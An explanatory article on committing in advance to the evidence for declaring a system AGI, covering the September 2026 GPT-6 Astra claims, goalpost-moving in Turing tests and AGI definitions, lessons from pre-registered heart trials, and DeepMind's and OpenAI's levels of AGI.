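# Committing in Advance to the Evidence That Would Show a System Is Generally Intelligent

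## Committing in advance, and the AGI claims of September 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Several AI companies have made building it their stated goal. People disagree about every more precise definition, so they also disagree about whether AGI already exists, and this is harder to settle because few of them said beforehand what would convince them. One way around this is an advance commitment, a public or contractual statement, made before anyone has seen the results, of what evidence would justify declaring that a system is AGI. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome before treating the first patient. This prevents them from choosing afterwards whichever measurement happened to improve, though they can still be wrong about the drug.

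### Three statements and no test

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he had been more careful a little earlier, when he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that AGI was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

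Brockman explained some of this vagueness in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said people at OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI was here, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". According to 卜淑情 in *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese summary of the same interview, he thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross the line most people draw for AGI. He gave this loose range even though he also said "For me personally, I do think we're there", as quoted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers.

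Earlier in the Stratechery interview, Brockman had praised Alan Turing for avoiding the same difficulty in 1950. Turing thought the word "intelligent" was too ill-defined to argue over, so he proposed testing whether a person could tell the machine from a human in conversation. When discussing AGI, Brockman's own test was whether a system "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", which depends on what each person already expects.

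Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he wrote those words on X over the following weekend. He tied the announcement to the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors that OpenAI had used to train Astra, with 400,000 more on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). It was his second such announcement of the year, as the title of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, whereas someone using a fixed criterion would need to announce AGI only once.

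Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Within the same few weeks, the company's president thought it had probably built AGI. The two views are compatible, because it is easy to say that one's product satisfies a term with no agreed meaning.

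None of the three named a test or the score that would count as passing it. Brockman did cite a result when he posted on launch day that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which the ARC Prize Foundation compares AI systems with people in unfamiliar puzzle environments, was now "saturated". (A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.) But he didn't say that beating this benchmark makes a system AGI, and the Foundation said it was making no such claim about Astra. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores, uses and safeguards, with no claim to AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's words as a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era had begun even though phones were still imperfect. That reading seems fair, and eras often become visible only later. But as Bauschard concedes, it also makes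 the claim hard to falsify.

### One definition, two verdicts

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen repeated that wording in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), a report on the Astra launch. This definition is more concrete than most, but two well-informed people can still apply it to the same model and disagree.

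Suppose that of every 100 hours of paid work in a country, people spend 40 at a computer and 60 on jobs like nursing, cooking and laying pipes. A new model does better than people in 35 of the 40 computer hours and can't do the rest. Ana and Ben agree on every fact about the model but interpret the charter differently. Ana takes it to be about work that software could conceivably do, so she gets 35 out of 40, or 88%, and says the model is AGI. Ben counts all paid work, gets 35%, and says it isn't.

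Now suppose Ben takes "economically valuable" to mean that he should weight each hour by its wage. Suppose also that an hour at a computer pays three times as much as an hour of the other work. The total is then 40 × 3 + 60 = 180 units of value, and the model covers 35 × 3 = 105 of them, or 58%. Ben has to change his answer to yes, although the model hasn't changed. If the model then becomes so cheap that wages for computer work collapse, he may have to change it back to no.

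Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made this point more generally when she told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, institutions, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also questioned another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. A reader of the charter also has to decide whether "outperform humans" refers to the average worker or a good specialist, and whether a system is "highly autonomous" if someone checks its output every hour.

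Astra's launch scores don't remove the problem. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Enthusiasts and sceptics can each cite a score that supports their view. A percentage also can't show that a system outperforms people without a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if skilled office workers scored 30%, but it would count against the claim if they scored 95%.

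Verdicts vary even more under other definitions. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, and such failures would refute a claim that Astra matches *all* human abilities, but not a claim that it can do *most* paid work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, however badly they did them. Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a research programme, has used Astra and finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. Musser reports both opinions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* and concludes that by some older definitions AGI is several years old, while by others today's systems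 still lack essential faculties.

Choosing a definition after the results are in is therefore almost the same as choosing the answer. Bauschard distinguishes six meanings of AGI in current use: a human-level generalist, an efficient learner, an economic worker, an autonomous agent, an inventor and the start of an era. Suppose a model had an even chance of satisfying each of six definitions, independently of the others. The chance that it fails all six is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, so an enthusiast who picks a definition afterwards has a 63 in 64 chance of finding one that the model satisfies. A sceptic has the same chance of finding one that it fails. Real definitions overlap, so the actual odds are less extreme, but both could still usually reach the verdict they wanted without saying anything false.

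Johnson goes further and doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it against. Her premise seems right, but it supports suspending judgement more than denying that Astra is AGI, since sceptics also need a fixed criterion to judge it against.

### The six parts of a commitment

Consider a family that has promised its daughter she may take the car out alone once she is "a good driver". A few months later she says she is one and her father says she isn't. Both are sincere, and both can bring up drives that support them. They would have had less to argue about if they had written down six things at the start:

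1. A definition: a good driver gets around town without endangering anyone.
2. A test with a pass mark: three half-hour drives in which the passenger never has to step in.
3. Test conditions: the family car, daylight, dry roads, a silent passenger, and one attempt a month.
4. A consequence: she gets the keys on Saturdays.
5. An adjudicator: her aunt, who doesn't want the car and doesn't pay for the insurance.
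6. A rule for amendment: if roadworks close the route, the aunt picks another one before the next drive, never after it.

An advance commitment about AGI needs the same six parts. The definition specifies what is in dispute, and it has to be narrow enough that Ana and Ben would do the same calculation. For the charter, this would mean stating whose work counts, how to weight it, and which people the system has to outperform.

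Researchers call the step from definition to test operationalisation, which means turning a concept into something one can measure. The test always leaves something out. Three half-hour drives in town in dry weather don't show whether the daughter can drive on a motorway at night, and she might practise the three routes until she can drive those and little else. The pass mark is the score or result needed to pass the test. Together, the tests and pass marks make up the criterion, which a system must meet before anyone is entitled to declare it generally intelligent. People who make bets or write forecasting questions call their written rules for settling them resolution criteria.

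Test conditions are everything besides the model that affects a score, such as tools, memory, budget, number of attempts and grading, and they can decide the result. Much depends on the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, its memory and what it sees during a test. The AGI Society's review gives two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. If the pass mark were 80% and the harness were not specified, both sides could claim to have won.

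A commitment also needs a consequence, or people have little reason to care whether the criterion is met. A trigger is a condition that brings a stated consequence into force, such as the end of a licence or a duty to add safeguards. OpenAI had one in operation the week Brockman made his remarks. Its written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, contains a "Critical" level for cyber ability, which Fried describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance in a safety framework or a law, at which stated duties begin. When OpenAI judged that Astra could reach this level, it slowed the release to do more safety testing, and it later limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI applied no such threshold to the question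 of whether Astra was generally intelligent, which it addressed in a closing line at a press briefing.

OpenAI was also the judge of its own cyber threshold. This is why the adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a system has met the criterion, is a separate part of the commitment. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that Astra runs on. These interests matter even if both men are sincere, as the daughter in the example is. Brockman left the decision to users, but they can't serve as the adjudicator because there are a billion of them, by his count, and they have no procedure for reaching a verdict.

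Finally, a commitment that has to last for years needs a rule for amendment. Benchmarks saturate, test questions leak into training data, and a definition that looked sensible in 2018 may turn out to have a gap. Without an amendment rule, people end up bound to a test they no longer believe in, or they quietly drop it. But a loose rule allows goalpost-moving, which is changing a criterion after seeing results because of which side they favour. The aunt's rule addresses this by requiring her to choose the new route before she knows how the next drive will go. An AGI commitment can include a similar requirement, and can also specify who may propose a change, what grounds they must give, and that results already in still count under the old wording.

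## Moving goalposts and justified changes of criterion

Sceptics complain that enthusiasts lower the standard for general intelligence until existing models meet it, and enthusiasts complain that sceptics raise it whenever a model gets close. Both have a point, because people have changed the standard in both directions since the 1990s. They sometimes had good reasons, and a rule for amending the standard has to allow justified changes.

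### Chess, Go and the Turing test

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some AI researchers were less impressed than worried that their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. The term therefore spread among people who had decided that winning at chess wasn't enough. Musser describes the same pattern after Go and the rise of chatbots. With every advance, the field redrew the boundary between human and machine to keep the two apart.

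The Turing test is better documented. In its standard form, a judge exchanges text messages with both a person and a machine and has to work out which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge held the two conversations side by side for up to five minutes and then chose. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, judges chose it over the real person in 73% of its games. With the same instructions, they chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without a persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. To check that the judges could spot a weak imitation, Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which judges still took for the human in 23% of its games.

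They first reported these results in March 2025. To answer the objection that five minutes is too short, they later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges took for the human 59% of the time. LLaMa scored 56% again, and ELIZA dropped to 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models see far less Finnish than English in training. They registered that prediction in advance, ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, and were wrong. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The criterion for passing was that judges do no better than chance by a standard statistical test, and the model met it. With only 36 games, this is a lenient criterion. By my calculation, using the simplest version of the same test, the model would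 still have passed if 23 judges had been right and 13 wrong. The nearly even split is therefore better evidence than the pass.

Turing never set a pass mark for his test. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, points out that he was predicting that, around the year 2000, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often quote this as a requirement. The choice of mark can decide the result. The same study describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and spotted the bots 60% of the time. Those bots would pass with a mark of 70%, but not if players had to do no better than chance.

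The reaction was muted. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard complained that GPT-4.5's success "barely made the news", according to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025). The experimenters changed their account of what the test shows. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures" and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Segersven and Henttonen now treat the game as a test of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, an idea they take from two decades of sociological research.

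The data support this demotion, although most people made it after the machines had won. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games and mostly made small talk. A good test of intelligence would also have separated a large language model from ELIZA, a script written in the 1960s, but OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA.

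### Lowering the bar

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could joke, understand Shakespeare, play office politics, grease a car and get into a fight. Common definitions of AGI later dropped the physical abilities. Mitchell told Scientific American that this happened once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

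Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important part of AGI, its generality, because they could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task and input, and dozens of languages, and could learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They compared these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They accepted that the models made up citations and got simple sums wrong, but said that fixing every such flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

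The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument "an epic act of goal-post shifting". In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) pointed to a definition he had written the year before, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term AGI. It required flexible, general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability at least "comparable" to a human's. The models of 2023 failed on reliability because they couldn't consistently multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in effect dropped that requirement.

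Marcus had made the same complaint about Legg earlier in 2023. Legg had described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and added that some people now set a standard that most humans wouldn't meet. Marcus replied that Legg's definition was like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He argued that nobody would buy a calculator because it was better than the average person at arithmetic, and that a general intelligence should likewise do what people ask of it or recognise that it can't.

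Marcus also insists, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, that his own goalposts have not moved. The wording of his definition certainly hasn't changed, but it sets no number for "comparable" reliability, so his idea of what would satisfy it could still change. The lists of concrete tasks he has offered for bets, which a later section covers, guard against this better than the definition does.

The strongest statement of 2026 that current systems are generally intelligent is a Comment in *Nature* by four academics at UC San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what the Turing test requires; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving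 in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They find that leading models already meet the first two and that few humans meet the third. They conclude that because we credit ordinary people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, we should credit the models with it too. They also accuse industry leaders of raising the standard by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which no individual person could show.

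The argument from consistency is good regardless of when it was made. The tiers are weaker evidence, because Chen and his colleagues published them after models had already met two of the three. In *Do we already have AGI?*, also from 2026, Todd rejects the comparison with individual people. He argues that employers don't hire people at random, so the useful comparison is with people skilled at each task, and that the models of early 2026 still fell short of that standard. He also worries that if people are told AGI is already here and life goes on as before, they may think it harmless and ignore warnings about more capable systems.

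### What naming a test first is worth

Naming a test in advance makes its result better evidence, because it stops people from picking the result they like. This is true even though the result is the same whether or not anyone predicted it.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new systems are AGI by some agreed definition. Before seeing any results, an observer should give each system a 30% chance of being AGI. Suppose also that an AGI passes a certain test 90% of the time and any other system passes it 20% of the time. If a company names this test beforehand, 270 AGIs and 140 other systems will pass, so a system that passes has a 66% chance of being AGI (270 out of 410).

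Suppose instead that the company runs five such independent tests and announces one that its system passed. Almost every AGI passes at least one. But a system that isn't AGI has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five, so 471 of the 700 systems that aren't AGI will also pass at least one. The announcement now raises the probability of AGI from 30% to only 39%.

Sceptics face the same problem if they choose the test after seeing the results. Failing a test named in advance is strong evidence against a system, but even a real AGI would fail at least one of five tests 41% of the time.

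| What someone reports | AGIs with this result (of 300) | Others with this result (of 700) | Chance that the system is AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on the test named beforehand | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| A pass picked from five tests | 300 | 471 | 39% |
| A failure on the test named beforehand | 30 | 560 | 5% |
| A failure picked from five tests | 123 | 700 | 15% |

The damage comes from the results the company leaves out. If its system passed one test and failed the other four, anyone who saw all five results would put the chance of AGI below one in a thousand. Someone who saw only the pass, and assumed the company had named that test beforehand, would put it at 66%. Publishing every result would help as much as naming one test in advance, provided outsiders could be sure they were seeing them all. Real benchmarks also overlap, which reduces the damage. If a system that passed one test always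 passed the other four, picking among them would make no difference.

### What happened when heart researchers declared their outcomes

Medicine offers some evidence of how much this matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had publicly registered their outcomes before publishing.

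In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the one they had declared. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, as in the five-test example, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They could rule out some explanations, such as a change in how often trials compared drugs with placebos. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. The 8% is also unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

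"Registered" here means only that the researchers registered the trial before publication, which may be long after they enrolled the first patient. By Kaplan and Irvin's list, 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Those teams may well have declared their outcomes before seeing any results, but registration alone doesn't prove it. A team can also register one outcome and quietly report another, which a reader discovers only by comparing the published paper with the registry entry. An AI company could likewise name a benchmark in advance and then quietly report a score from a more favourable harness.

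A team that keeps its commitment can still mislead people if it committed to the wrong measure. One of the two later successes, a trial called SANDS, had declared artery wall thickness as its main outcome. The treatment improved that measure, but patients who received it had no fewer heart attacks or other cardiovascular events, and had more side effects.

Strictness can also lead researchers to ignore useful evidence. The Coronary Drug Project of 1975 found that niacin had not reduced deaths by the end of the trial's planned period. An unplanned follow-up later found fewer deaths among patients who had taken it. Kaplan and Irvin rightly still count the trial as a null result, but it would have been foolish to ignore the later finding. The sensible response was to test niacin again with the outcome declared in advance. A trial called AIM-HIGH did so in patients who were already taking statins,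 and found no benefit.

### When a change of criterion is justified

The same approach works for AGI. Someone who finds a fault in a criterion after the results are in can propose a better one for the next system without rewriting the verdict on the last. Three conditions separate this from goalpost-moving:

1. Someone could have stated the flaw without knowing which side the change would help.
2. Whoever changes the criterion announces the change and the reason for it before the next results come in.
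3. They report the verdict under the old criterion alongside the verdict under the new one.

An easy way to check the first condition is to imagine the opposite result. Deep Blue could only play chess, and that would have been just as true if Kasparov had won, so it is a fair reason for not treating chess as a test of general intelligence. Another good sign is that opponents agree on the flaw. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived and Marcus thought it was nowhere near, but all three warned against relying on professional exams, because a model's training may have prepared it for those exact questions.

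The condition applies to the reason for a change, whatever the motives of the person who gives it. Researchers dropped physical tasks from the definition when robots were failing at them, which looks suspicious. But Chen and his colleagues defend the omission by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence nobody doubted although he could barely move. People could have made the same argument with a different example in 1970, before anyone knew how robots would turn out. The researchers should still have told their readers that the machines had failed by Minsky's standard.

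Jones and Bergen's longer Turing test meets all three conditions. Five minutes might be too short whichever side wins, they registered the 15-minute version before running it, and they published both sets of results so readers can compare them. LLaMa's score among people recruited online fell from 65% to 56% when judges had more time. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% is harder to interpret, because the model changed along with the time limit.

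Whether someone who dismisses the Turing test has moved the goalposts depends on what they said before. The philosophers John Searle, in 1980, and Ned Block, in 1981, objected that a machine could pass by mimicry alone, as Segersven and Henttonen recall. Anyone who agreed with them then can dismiss GPT-4.5's score of 73% without changing position. Someone who accepted the test until 2025 may have good grounds for dropping it, since GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same, but they should acknowledge that a machine has passed the test they used to accept.

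Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had a defensible reason for changing the criterion, since breadth and reliability are different and a definition could reasonably require only one of them. But they did not report how the models did under the old criterion. If they had written that the models of 2023 failed the definition Marcus had agreed on with Legg and Goertzel, and then argued that breadth alone was the better criterion, Marcus could still have disagreed, but he would have had much less reason to accuse them of shifting the goalposts.

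## Choosing a definition: the levels-of-AGI taxonomies

Marcus's disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig was partly about whether a system that does many things unreliably can be generally intelligent. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed rating the breadth of a system's abilities separately from their quality, and replacing the question "is it AGI?" with a series of levels. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024) describes the scheme. Shane Legg, whose definition Marcus had compared to a lowered basketball rim, is one of the eight.

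### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues went through nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from their strengths and faults:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system needn't think as people do or be conscious, and nobody has an agreed test for consciousness anyway.
2. Require both generality and performance. A model that can write code or do maths, but isn't reliably right, is broad without being good enough.
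3. Count cognitive tasks but not physical ones. Handling objects makes a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it. AGI does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that can do a job qualifies even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of the workplace.
5. Use realistic tasks that people value, even when they are harder to score automatically.
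6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

Leaving out physical tasks would largely settle Ana and Ben's argument about the charter, because most of the work that only Ben counts is physical.

The second and sixth principles produce a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a limited set of tasks, from general ones. Morris and colleagues filled it in with the systems of 2023:

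| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
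| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

A general system has to reach the required performance on most tasks, and it may do much better on some. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. This makes the levels more demanding than they sound. If 2% of adults can program, a system that matches the median programmer programs better than 99% of adults. Because nobody has every skill, a system that reached the median on every task would have a wider range of skills than any living person.

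The ratings in the general column are now out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, still described the systems of about 2024 as Emerging AGI on this scheme. Astra's FrontierMath score shows that mathematics is no longer a weak spot. But nobody can simply repeat the 2023 exercise on Astra, because the ratings were approximate judgements that weren't based on a standard test.

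Morris and colleagues also placed rival definitions on the grid. They say Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use "AGI" for level 1, Legg uses it for level 2, and OpenAI's charter uses it for something closer to level 4. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is years away may therefore agree about what the models can do. If the match with the charter is right, then under OpenAI's own definition Brockman needed a system in the top 1% of skilled adults at most tasks before announcing the AGI era. The match is loose, though, because the charter mentions no percentiles.

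The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", whereas Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. The scale runs from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where AI is an agent acting on its own. At levels 1 to 4, AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant that people call on when they want it, an equal collaborator, and an expert that leads the work while people advise. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible without requiring it, so a company could build AGI and use it only as a consultant.

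In 2023, "Levels of AGI" predicted that full autonomy, its level 5, would probably require at least a Virtuoso AGI, and it listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible. People now let agents work through their browsers and spreadsheets, but it doesn't follow that Astra is a Virtuoso AGI. The forecast may have been wrong, or today's agents may fall short of level 5, which also implies that a system does what people want without constant supervision and consults them when it should.

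### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark because they thought people from many organisations and disciplines should help design one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later DeepMind framework, calls the levels a "first step". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) studies how well AGI definitions work as public standards. It points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The grid narrows down which humans but leaves the tasks and conditions mostly open.

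The table uses a hypothetical system to show how much these choices matter. For each of eight tasks, it gives the percentage of people the system beats in each of three comparison groups.

| Task | Adults with the skill, unaided | The same adults with their usual tools | The most experienced fifth, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short report | 95 | 93 | 75 |
| Translating a contract | 97 | 80 | 85 |
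| Writing a small program | 99 | 85 | 95 |
| Solving maths problems | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| Answering medical questions | 92 | 70 | 60 |
| Planning a project | 60 | 52 | 0 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The last column follows from the first if the most experienced fifth of people are also the best fifth. A system that beats 95% of everyone beats the bottom 80% and another 15%, which is three-quarters of the top 20%.

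The system's level now depends on the comparison group and on how many tasks it has to pass:

| Share of tasks required | Adults with the skill, unaided | With their usual tools | The most experienced fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Expert | Competent | Competent |
| At least three-quarters | Competent | Competent | Emerging |
| At least nine-tenths | Emerging | Emerging | Emerging |

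Against unaided adults, for example, it reaches the 90th percentile on five of the eight tasks, which makes it an Expert AGI if the rule is "more than half". It reaches the 50th percentile on seven, or 88%, which makes it a Competent AGI under a three-quarters rule but not under a nine-tenths rule.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Suppose the testers add two that the system does badly, such as recalling the details of a month-old project and judging a colleague's mood. The system is then at the 90th percentile on five of ten tasks, no longer a majority, so its best rating drops from Expert to Competent. If the testers also require it to pass the task of knowing when to ask for help, its rating is Emerging in every cell. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities key prerequisites for generality, but leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks.

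"Levels of AGI" is also unclear about what share of tasks a system must pass. It defines the levels by performance on "most" tasks, and says that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. Yet it expects the eventual requirement to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%. The invented system could be an Expert AGI if a majority is enough, but only an Emerging AGI if a very high percentage is required.

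But the paper also says that to show a system isn't an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Walsh's tasks that are trivial for eight-year-olds might qualify, even if the system passed 95% of the benchmark. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore both quote the paper accurately to support opposite verdicts.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They lean towards realistic comparisons, such as judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids. That makes sense for cars, but in a test of a general system, a person allowed to consult the model being tested could always submit its answer. The model could then hardly ever beat the human baseline, and every improvement in the model would raise that baseline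 too. Anyone writing a commitment can avoid this by naming the tools allowed and the year they date from.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) offers a way to specify some of the missing details. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the system must meet that level's threshold in *every* family. If knowing when to ask for help were a family with a threshold at the 50th percentile, the invented system would stay below Competent however good its maths became.

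Once someone has set the thresholds, anyone can work out the verdict. But a single weak family can hold a system back indefinitely, which many people would find too strict. The scheme also reserves the label "AGI" for systems that show sustained, autonomous self-improvement, a requirement that appears in neither OpenAI's charter nor the DeepMind grid. Under this rule, a system could do every office job and still not qualify. Precise thresholds therefore don't remove the need to choose a definition.

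### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff a different list at a company meeting in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording. Stages 1 to 5 are chatbots, which can converse; reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

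These stages rank systems by what people could use them for, with few details on how well the systems must perform. In the fuller Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral, the closest things to a pass mark are that reasoners should handle basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools, and that agents should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI told its staff that it was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. That September, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), Altman said that o1, a new model that worked through problems before answering, was taking the company to the beginning of stage 2. Outsiders had no published test they could use to check this claim.

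OpenAI wrote on X in July 2024 that the levels were "a work in progress and we'll share more soon" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2024). Goldman (2024) pointed out a larger gap in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, which is that the list never mentions AGI. She asked whether OpenAI would claim to have reached AGI at stage 5, at stage 4 or at some unannounced stage 6. A stage 5 AI, which does the work of a whole organisation, would already do more than any single person can, so a company that wanted AGI to mean roughly human ability might well claim it earlier.

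Without pass marks, it is unclear what a system must do to reach stage 4. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Other mathematicians still had to scrutinise it. A correct proof would put OpenAI at stage 4 if aiding one discovery is enough, but it wouldn't settle the question if innovators have to produce new ideas regularly and in many fields. Someone also has to specify which system the stage describes because, as the AGI Society points out, Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do together.

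The order of the stages is also a forecast. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps with discovery but can't hold a conversation, so as the list is worded, it could be at stage 4 without having reached stage 1. The DeepMind grid avoids this problem by putting AlphaFold in the narrow column.

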